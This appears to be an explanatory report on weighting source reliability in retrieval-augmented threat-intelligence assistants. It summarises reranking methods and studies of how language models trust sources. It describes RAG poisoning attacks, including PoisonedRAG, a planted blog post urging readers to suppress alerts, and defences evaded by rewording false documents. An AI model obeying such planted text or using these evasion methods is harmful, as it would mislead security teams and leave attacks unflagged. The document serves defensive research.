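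That filter evaluates text rather than sources, but source scores can also change when they are exported. EclecticIQ's platform, for example, exports a confidence of 65 as 50. A cut-off of 60 would then exclude the report, although it might still rank above most of the others.

Reranking is less strict, because it only moves low-tier passages down the list. If the software has room for five passages and finds five good ones, it leaves out the low-tier text, but if it finds only two, it fills the other three places with weaker passages.

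A designer can also leave the selection of passages unchanged and label each passage with its tier. This keeps the most information, but it works only if the model weights the labels correctly.

Ordinary software checks the tier of the evidence before it lets the assistant act, so the limits on actions do not depend on the model's judgment. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, relates such checks to the older computer security principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs.

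The usual version has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Applied strictly, this rule would help the attacker in the workstation case. The assistant reads the advisory and the blog post together, so its conclusion that the address is dangerous would count as untrusted, and it could not block the address. The blogger could stop the response just by getting a post retrieved.

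*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking becomes pointless. It also describes a remedy called endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. An analyst's approval could serve as an endorsement. The software could also ask the model the same question again, giving it only action-tier passages. If the advisory alone leads to the same conclusion, the block can go ahead.

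The tier that an action requires should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. IACD's *Shareable Workflows for Scoring and Responding to Indicators of Compromise* (2020) describes a pilot in which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory scored indicators to show the impact of acting on them. Blocking a new domain that no computer in the company has ever contacted can hardly disrupt anything, so a C-rated warning might be enough. Closing an alert should require much better evidence, because attackers often want alerts closed. It is reasonable to let a mention-tier claim open an investigation but never close one.

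### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

To rerank, the software needs a number for each source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the formula

score = similarity × λ

where λ is the source prior, a fixed number for how reliable that type of source is. They chose these values by judgement for health information.

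| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Under these priors, a source that nobody has judged starts near the bottom, almost as low as AI-generated text, whereas people who know the Admiralty scale place F between the good letters and the bad ones.

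Here is the formula applied to the workstation case, with invented similarity scores and one added document, a general government guide to network logging that doesn't mention the address.

| Passage | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Government logging guide | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Blog post | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Community feed entry | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

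Suppose the assistant can read only two passages. Ranked by similarity alone, these would be the blog post and the feed entry, which both call the address harmless. With the priors applied, they are the advisory and the logging guide. The advisory is the best source, but the guide takes up a place without helping. A government page outranks a blog whenever its similarity is more than 56% of the blog's (0.50 ÷ 0.90, the ratio of their priors), so official but barely relevant text can displace specific reports.

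Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on ten questions and 120 health documents, including ten false ones they wrote themselves. The software took the 15 documents most similar to each question and kept the five with the best scores. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%.

The protection against false documents was much weaker. Their average share of the five places fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 places out of 50 to 14. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This was even though the test was easy, since every false document was accurately labelled as a low-value source, either "user-generated" or "AI-generated". In a further test, false documents with better labels than they deserved were harder to push down.

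A penalty removes a false document only if at least five of the other 14 candidates then score better. It can also push down honest low-rated documents, and the researchers think this let false ones move up on the two questions with worse results.

They also varied the spread between the highest and lowest priors, using four of the questions. Without priors, half of the retrieved documents were relevant. A spread of 0.25 raised this to 55% and the original spread of 0.65 raised it to 80%, but a spread of 0.89 gave no further improvement. So the priors had to differ a lot to have much effect. The researchers report only relevance for these variations, so it is unclear whether a wider spread kept out more false documents. With so few questions, all of these results are exploratory.

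### Adding similarity and reliability

Other systems add the two numbers. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) gives relevance a weight of 0.6 and the credibility of the website's domain a weight of 0.4. With these weights and the priors above, the advisory scores 0.78, the blog post 0.71, the logging guide 0.66 and the feed entry 0.64. The blog post now ranks above the guide, so an assistant with room for two passages would read the advisory and the blog post, which disagree about the address.

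Li and Zubiaga used the formula to help a model decide whether a tweet contained a checkable claim. The combined score worked slightly better than relevance or credibility alone. With credibility alone, the model found more of the checkable claims but also raised more false alarms, and they explain that trustworthy sources are not always directly relevant.

Garg, Raj and Anitha (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, score passages with a weighted sum that includes a version of the Admiralty letters. When the model has little confidence in its own knowledge, the system answers from the retrieved text alone if the best passage scores above a threshold, and answers "unknown" if it scores below.

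The formula needs a number for every letter, including F, and Garg and colleagues do not publish theirs. Few people would think to check the value for F, but it can change the assistant's answer. Suppose the system retrieves only the blog post, uses the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and has a threshold of 0.6. If F counts as 0.5, the post scores 0.71 and the assistant calls the address harmless. If F counts as 0, the post scores 0.51 and the assistant answers "unknown".

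Garg and colleagues tested the system only on very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and did not compare versions with and without the letters, so their results don't show whether the letters helped.

### How AuthRank scores a document

The priors above require someone to classify each source. AuthRank, a method from Jia and colleagues, instead computes a score from how documents in a collection build on each other. It works in five steps.

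1. **Inferred citations.** Threat reports rarely cite one another, so a language model compares pairs of documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far one continues the other's discussion. To save time, it skips pairs with a similarity of 0.5 or less. The software adds a link from the newer document to the older one, with the rating as its weight.
2. **PageRank.** This is the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. A document scores well if many documents link to it, especially ones with high scores themselves.
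3. **Time decay.** A document keeps its full score for a set period. After that, the score falls by one percentage point of its original value each month.
4. **Author credibility.** The software averages the scores of an author's earlier documents and adds the result to the score of the new one. It then rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1.
5. **Reranking.** To fill k places, the software retrieves the 2k most similar passages, sorts them by AuthRank and keeps the top k. The model receives the scores with an instruction to prefer high ones.

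The PageRank step gives each document

score = 0.15/n + 0.85 × (the sum of what its citing documents pass on)

where n is the number of documents. Each citing document divides its own score among the documents it links to, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose a collection holds the advisory, two later vendor reports that link only to the advisory, and the blog post. Nothing links to the blog post or the vendor reports, so each scores 0.15/4 = 0.0375. The advisory scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375) = 0.101, or 2.7 times as much as the blog post.

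Jia and colleagues added time decay so that old documents would not crowd out new ones, but the decay is slow. If the advisory starts with 2.7 times the score of a new, uncited document, the two scores become equal only after 63 months of decay. Author credibility helps a new report only if its author already has documents in the collection.

Jia and colleagues left negative links for disagreement out of the method because an attacker could use them to push honest reports down the ranking. Retrieving by similarity first also reduces the logging-guide problem, since a famous but irrelevant document is less likely to be retrieved.

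### What the AuthRank tests found

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a general question-and-answer collection, with one to five false documents planted for each question. In most cases, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15%. MS MARCO has no dates or authors, so the test left out time decay and author credibility.

Those false documents came from an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG. Kumar and Sahaym found that its released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every false passage. Some defences seem to rely on this. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question and changed nothing else, the share of false passages that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. They did not test AuthRank, which uses links instead of wording, but the shared opening might affect which documents the model links, so its gain may not carry over to more natural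 text.

The second test was closer to threat intelligence. Jia and colleagues collected about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and reference pages, and wrote ten false passages for each of five questions about well-known attacker groups.

| Group and question | Planted answer | Best genuine source's score | Best false passage's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear: which country? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
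| Fancy Bear: what kind of organisation? | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Lazarus Group: which targets? | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
| Scattered Spider: what purpose? | Corporate red team | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Scattered Spider: what does the name mean? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |

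For the question about Scattered Spider's purpose, the software retrieved only false passages, so reranking had no true passage to move up. The model gave no answer because even the best passage had a low score.

The four correct answers are weaker evidence than they look, because these groups are famous and a model may have learned the answers in training. Jia and colleagues do not report running these questions without the scores for comparison.

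They do report one for a case very similar to the workstation alert. An attacker sets up a domain for a future campaign and publishes a blog post that calls it a harmless update service and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. Without AuthRank, the assistant called the domain benign. With AuthRank, the post scored only 0.05, a less similar document ranked first, and the assistant said it did not know whether the domain was malicious. That is the right answer as long as the system keeps an alert open when the assistant doesn't know.

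In all these tests, the attacker knows nothing about the scoring. An attacker who understood it could inflate the score, for example by publishing several posts that build on each other.

A similar assumption weakened *TriShieldRAG*, a layered defence from Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026). It screens documents on arrival, reranks them partly by provenance and lets three models vote on the answer. Against the original PoisonedRAG attack, it cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the repeated question from the false documents and gave them plausible titles. All 500 documents they tested passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

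The reranking and the vote did not make up for the failed screening. On that collection, they stopped working reliably once false passages made up about 21% of the retrieved text. AuthRank did better in the Cozy Bear case, where retrieval returned only one genuine article. This is probably because AuthRank scores documents by their links across the whole collection, but the test did not include attacks on those links.

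### First reports often come from ungraded sources

Any system that favours established sources will be slow to notice a new threat. AuthRank gives low scores to both an honest first report from an unknown author and a planted blog post, because nothing in the collection supports either yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how many honest reports the method would push down. Such gaps are common. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of poisoning defences, and 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of honest documents wrongly flagged) for the settings a user would run.

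First reports of exploitation come from many sources. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Seventy-nine sources were first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. The top six were first for 267 flaws, and the other 73 averaged about three each. CISA was first for only 19, or 4%.

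Three first reports in six months is little evidence for a letter grade, so a company might rate many of those 73 sources F. Some are probably large software makers that have earned a grade in other ways. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells this kind of data and has an interest in showing that official lists are incomplete. Even so, an assistant that read only CISA's reports would have learned of most of these flaws late, if at all.

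Emeksiz and colleagues illustrate the delay with MOVEit, a file-transfer product that attackers began exploiting on a large scale on 27 May 2023. The maker published its advisory four days after the exploitation began, and CISA published its own after 11 days.

The same study also offers some support for relying on a few good sources. Leading vendors' research and US-CERT alerts together covered 50 of the 54 attacks. But the researchers included only attacks that had left some public sign by the day they happened, and counted reports published afterwards as coverage. Those choices favour thorough sources over early ones.

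A designer could open one place to new sources. If the software retrieves five passages, it could choose four by weighted score and the fifth by similarity to the query alone. An attacker's passage could take that place and might waste an analyst's time with a false alarm, but it could not close an alert if the software limits the actions a passage can trigger. An honest researcher's passage could warn the company of a new attack days before an official advisory appeared.

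## Which sources do language models believe when no grade is given?

Weights and filters decide which passages reach the model, but the software drops the grades from many of them first. The model then has only clues in the text to the source, such as a web address or an agency's name. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much these clues change a model's answers.

### A default ranking of sources

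*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested language models with invented facts and sources, because a model's training may already favor a particular answer or newspaper. The study took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one value at a time, such as a date of birth. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact, with nothing to make either version more plausible. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

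Thirteen open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, read both tables and chose between answers A and B. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each letter, and ran every pair in both orders because many models favour one position. Their measure is

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

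Suppose a model gives answer A a 52% chance when neither table has a source. The researchers then label table A as coming from a civil registry and table B as coming from a social media user, and the chance rises to 70%. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 18 percentage points, which leaves out any leaning unrelated to the sources.

Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether private people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Rewording the instructions did not change the overall order. The order also held for 11 models when they could answer that the question had no answer, although most still favoured picking a side.

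An address that attackers rented last week is as unfamiliar to a model as an invented person, so the result probably carries over to the workstation case. Without a grade, a model would lean towards the national response team's advisory over the blog post, as long as the text identifies the publisher, which a passage from the middle of the advisory may not do. All 13 models preferred even a social media user's table to one marked "No source available". When the researchers left that phrase out, the models still preferred tables attributed to institutions over unlabelled ones, but attributing a table to an individual had mixed effects.

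All the models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not just responding to big numbers. Popularity is a poor guide to the reliability of forum posts, because the person behind a popular account may know nothing about malware.

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show how it will behave. Schuster and colleagues asked models this question and compared the models' answers with their choices between tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answers and choices were significantly opposed.

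### Familiar names can outweigh better content

The models in that experiment are fairly old, and they answered without reasoning first. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers worked out which sites each model preferred by comparing items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the list.

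The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on an item made models choose it more often, so the name itself accounted for part of the preference.

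A security assistant could make the same mistake by choosing a well-known vendor's vague report over an unknown researcher's detailed one. Shopping is only a rough guide to threat intelligence, but *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences when 12 models compared news stories with the same content but different outlets' names. Telling the models to disregard the source mostly did not work.

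Some assistants read web pages as screenshots, so an outlet's logo can also affect whether they believe it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found that an outlet's name, logo or web domain could outweigh the evidence in an article, while a named author or the page layout did not. The model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave eight outlets credibility scores that had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, but it overrated the Daily Mail. A model's default ranking can therefore be sensible overall and still wrong about a particular publisher.

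### Repeating a claim can beat a better source

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against social media sources in three ways. The figures are average percentage-point changes in preference, relative to having a single table on each side.

| Social media side | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.90 |
| The same table twice from one account | 30.04 |
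| One table that names two accounts | 6.17 |

All the models switched to the social media answer in both versions with a repeated table. They kept the government's answer when a single table named two accounts.

The two versions with large effects both repeated the text. Two accounts moved the models only about 4 points more than one account posting twice. When the researchers kept the second account but removed the repeated text, most of the effect disappeared. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the claim appeared, and hardly at all to how many people made it.

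A value that appears twice in the input may simply have two chances to influence the model's prediction, though the experiment does not establish the cause. Schuster and colleagues compare the result with the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

This bias works against the advisory in the workstation case, because the community feed copied the blog post and a model may read "harmless" twice and "attacker" once. A single forum post could have the same effect, because many retrieval systems cut documents into overlapping passages and the model may read the same claim twice. The bias can also work against an honest source. If two researchers confirm a finding and the software condenses their reports into one entry with both names, the second confirmation may add little weight.

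The researchers told the models to assess the sources behind each answer and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved answers towards the government source, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

Training worked better on the one model they tried, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

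loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student; repetition)

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. In both terms, the teacher reads the version without repetition. The first term keeps the student close to the original model in ordinary cases. The second teaches it to answer as if the extra copy were not there.

The training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Together, the training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in comparisons between a government table and one without a source. The cut was 78.3% when the other table came from social media. But the combination also weakened the preference for the government table over the unsourced one, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

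Real copies are harder to handle than the identical tables in the test. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in that test. Both remedies might fail on a feed entry that paraphrases a blog post, but Schuster and colleagues did not test paraphrased copies.

### When the only source is a bad one

Ranking sources is little use when there is only one to read. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of real sites and labelled with those sites' addresses. The sites ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. They instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

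The test has three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contains the answer, and the model should say it does not know. In the second, a good and a bad source disagree, and the model should follow the good one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out the bad source's claims. The table gives the error rates with 4chan as the bad source and, in the last two tasks, Britannica as the good one.

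| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan against Britannica | 4chan's claim in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When Britannica and 4chan disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always followed Britannica, but when 4chan was its only source, it repeated 4chan's answer 99% of the time. So it could tell the sources apart but still used the bad one. Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that every model could correctly say which sources were better when asked separately.

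Gemini 2.5 Pro made a related mistake on real news articles. It sometimes answered "I don't know" to a question on which Reuters and an unreliable site disagreed, even while explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy. Early in its reasoning for a summary, it flagged a fan fiction story as needing caution, but the summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in that story.

All the models trusted Reddit more than the other bad sources. When Britannica was paired with Reddit, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 included Reddit's claim in 57% to 68% of their summaries. Including it isn't always wrong, since Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy and nothing in the documents contradicted the claim. But a security summary should at least attribute any forum claim it includes.

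Document order mattered for some models. Llama 3.3 70B did better when the reliable source came first, and GPT-4o often did better when it came last, so putting the advisory at the top won't fix the problem for every model.

These are 2025 models, and the ones that reason before answering were better at resolving contradictions, so current models may do better still. The documents were synthetic, and some models occasionally suspected this. Even so, the first task matters most for new threats. If an assistant finds only a forum post about an address, telling it to ignore doubtful sources may not make it answer "unknown".

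### Misjudging a source, or failing to use the judgement

A model may believe a bad source because it rates the source as good, or it may rate the source correctly and believe it anyway. A grade beside the passage would correct the first error but not necessarily the second. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that distinguishes the two errors.

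One study tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers, such as a country's pupil–teacher ratio in a given year. After each answer, the researchers told the model that a named news site had given a figure, then asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites had reliability scores drawn from several existing rating systems. If a model first answers 20, is told that a site gave 40, and then answers 30, it has moved by 10. A sensible model should move further for reliable sites than for unreliable ones.

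The models gave little weight to a site's reliability. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 0 means no relationship. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again, and told them to move further for better sites. The models' ratings were moderately good, with a correlation of 0.41 with the independent scores. But the models followed their own ratings only loosely, even when told to use them. The correlation between a model's rating and how far it moved was 0.46. The exercise helped a little, raising the correlation between how far the models moved and the independent scores to 0.089.

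Supplying correct Admiralty grades would solve at most half of the problem. Models may also give the label too much weight rather than too little. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their initially correct trivia answers when told that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer.

Two differences between the tasks may explain why these correlations are near zero when Schuster and colleagues found a clear ranking. Their models compared different kinds of source, while Learn2Discern used only news sites. Their models also saw both sources at once, as in the SMeL Test's contradiction task, while the models tested on Learn2Discern saw one site at a time. An assistant may therefore do reasonably well with an advisory and a forum post side by side, but badly with a single post or with two security blogs of very different quality.

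Newer and larger models were no better at judging sources, but they were better at resisting false claims. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when given a wrong figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This resistance depends on the model already being able to answer correctly, so it would not help with a new threat. The models also made the best use of outside information on the question sets where their own answers were already most accurate.

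The test may resemble hearsay, because the user reports what a site said. The researchers reran it with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, presenting the claim as something the model had found in a web search, and the results did not change. The rerun still did not test a full retrieval system with whole documents, which might offer more clues to a source's quality.

### How far a good record reaches

An analyst who trusts a vendor on malware may still doubt its guesses about which group is responsible. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), Guan tested whether language models limit their trust in this way. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

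Each model read a 20-week log of two fictional villagers' forecasts of the river level. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The model then rated claims that one of them endorsed, from 0 to 100. The difference between its ratings of claims endorsed by each villager shows how much their records affected its ratings.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause of a village event | Spiritual cause of the same event |
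|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used a source's record to judge its new forecasts, which is encouraging for a security team that wants to give its assistant a source's past results instead of a letter grade. Five of them also used the record to judge claims about natural causes, such as whether a fever came from conditions in the goat pens, but barely used it for claims about spiritual causes, such as whether burial-ground spirits caused the fever. Llama 3.3 70B hardly used it for anything except new forecasts.

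The models initially rated the spiritual claims close to zero, so a villager's record could make little difference. Guan therefore had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. The gap remained for Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and, less clearly, DeepSeek-V3, but it closed for Qwen. There were only eight pairs of causes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Five models limited how far a source's record in one subject counted in another, but much more loosely than an analyst needs. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing why people have a fever, yet it added 18 to 30 points. A model might similarly let a vendor's record in malware analysis support the vendor's claim about who was behind an attack.

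Models may judge sources they know from training differently depending on the topic. Khan and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. A small national response team or a new security blog is unlikely to have such a well-known speciality, so the software would have to state which kinds of claim the source's record covers.

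## Do language models give a stated grade the right weight?

Models judge publishers unevenly when given only a name. A grade beside the passage should help if the model changes its answer by about the right amount. For a source of known accuracy, probability theory gives that amount.

### How far a source of known accuracy should move a belief

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. This factor does not depend on the starting odds.

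Suppose the analyst in the workstation case thinks there is a 20% chance that the address belongs to attackers, or odds of 1 to 4. A source that is right about 95% of addresses then calls it malicious. The source would do this 95% of the time if the address were malicious and 5% of the time if it were harmless, so its verdict multiplies the odds by a factor of 19. The odds become 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. If the source were right only 55% of the time, the factor would be 1.22 and the probability would rise to 23%.

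Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about +2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. The 95% source adds ln 19, or 2.94, to the log-odds, whatever the analyst believed beforehand.

A source's accuracy limits how much its report can add to the evidence. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model judges which of two urns a chip came from. It also gets a report from a simulated reporter, who draws another chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. The report can therefore add at most ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the log-odds, and it adds less if both urns contain chips of each colour.

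Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different formula. Suppose there are four options, and the source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. When it names an option, the log-odds of that option should change by

ln (3r / (1 − r))

This gives a change of +4.04 for a source that is right 95% of the time. At 25% the change is 0, because the source is guessing. At 5% the change is −1.85, because an answer from a source that is nearly always wrong is evidence against that answer.

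If 95% of a response team's published warnings proved right, then 95% is already a fair estimate of the chance that its next typical warning is right. The factor of 19 applies only to a source that gives verdicts on addresses in general.

### Small models barely respond to stated accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much a suggested answer changes a model's choice. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, and added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)." The models were small enough that they could ask each question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, and count how often the model chose the hinted option. They let the models reason in writing before answering.

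On average, a given hint added about the same amount to the log-odds whether the hinted option started at 10% or at 90%. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, but the amounts were far too large. A professor's hint added 3.86 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 3.42 for Gemma 4 E2B. The hint "My dog thinks the answer is (C)" added 2.40 for Qwen and 2.08 for Gemma, enough to raise an option from 50% to about 90%.

The researchers then attributed the suggestion to a predictor with a stated accuracy, and explained that when it was wrong, it chose at random among the wrong options. The table shows the average change in log-odds on 200 questions per model.

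| Stated accuracy | Correct change | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

As a predictor's accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the correct change rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. By the formula, Gemma's responses to every predictor in the table would suit one that is right 60% to 69% of the time, and Qwen's would suit one that is right 81% to 95% of the time.

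Qwen trusted the 95% predictor by almost exactly the right amount, but only because it trusted every predictor nearly that much. A designer who tested it only with good sources would have wrongly concluded that it weighed sources well.

Both models also moved towards the answer of a predictor that was supposedly never right. Qwen chose the hinted option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, up from 49% without a hint, when they should have ruled it out. They responded correctly to a plain denial, as "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" lowered the log-odds of the denied option by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. The models seem to have failed to infer what a source's bad record implies about its claim, and an E rating relies on the same inference.

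### Warnings weaken the pull of a bad source

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The hint still added about 0.44 on average for both models, which would raise an option from 50% to 61%. The effect varied widely between questions. The models rejected the suggestion in some responses because of the stated intent, but treated it as an instruction in others.

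To imitate retrieval, the researchers put the professor's and the dog's hints inside an excerpt from an outside question-and-answer page. In some runs they added a sentence before the excerpt, warning the model that the excerpt was untrusted and that it should not rely on the suggested answer. Nearly all the suggested answers were wrong.

| Hint in the excerpt | Model | Without warning | With warning |
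|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Qwen 3.5 2B | +3.67 | +1.71 |
| Professor | Gemma 4 E2B | +3.60 | +2.06 |
| Dog | Qwen 3.5 2B | +2.01 | +0.99 |
| Dog | Gemma 4 E2B | +3.18 | +1.63 |

The warning cut the effect roughly in half. Even the smallest remaining change, 0.99, would raise the probability of a wrong option from 50% to 73%. A small model will therefore probably lean towards a blog post even when a designer puts "treat the following as unreliable" above it.

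Training may be the cause. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whether the hint came from an informative source or a useless one. The model learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. They had no access to the training history of Qwen or Gemma, so they could not check whether the same thing happened in those models.

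Malicious hints worked better on the questions where ordinary hints had the most effect. On the questions where Qwen had responded most to a friend's hint, a malicious hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 on questions picked at random. A security team could use harmless hints to find the questions on which its assistant is easiest to sway, and an attacker with access to the same model could do the same.

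These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the method needs so many repeated answers that it would take a lot of compute on large ones. It also works best on questions where the model is unsure. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that if a model already puts a claim at 100%, supporting evidence can't raise it.

### Four larger models respond in four ways

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They used 11 versions of each prompt and collected 220,000 answers. Some prompts included the sentence "A source that is correct N% of the time chose option X", where X was always wrong. The table shows the adoption rate for questions that the model answered correctly without the sentence.

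| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated percentage. Claude treated the 90% source differently from the 20% and 50% sources, which it treated alike. Regardless of the percentage, GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answer, and Qwen adopted the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

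A low adoption rate isn't always the best result. If a model spreads its doubt evenly over the other options, then under Bayes' rule it should adopt the source's answer whenever the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 80% sure should therefore switch to the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time. It will sometimes give up a correct answer, but it will be right more often overall.

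GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without help, so it had little reason to be more than 90% sure of most of its answers. At 9.6%, it probably deferred too little, and Gemma's 58.6% may be closer to correct. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure the models' confidence, so their results don't show how much deference would have been right.

Each model adopted an answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert than when it came from the 90% source. When the prompt said "A subject expert chose option X", with no figure, the adoption rate was 17% for GPT-5.4, 37% for both Claude and Qwen, and 66% for Gemma. An attacker might therefore outweigh a defender's numerical grade by attributing a claim to an expert. The wording alone may explain part of the gap, since the researchers tried only one sentence for each kind of source.

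The models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. They also didn't report how often a neutral extra sentence made a model switch to the same wrong option, so the 1% to 3% rates could be ordinary variation.

### Labels on search results

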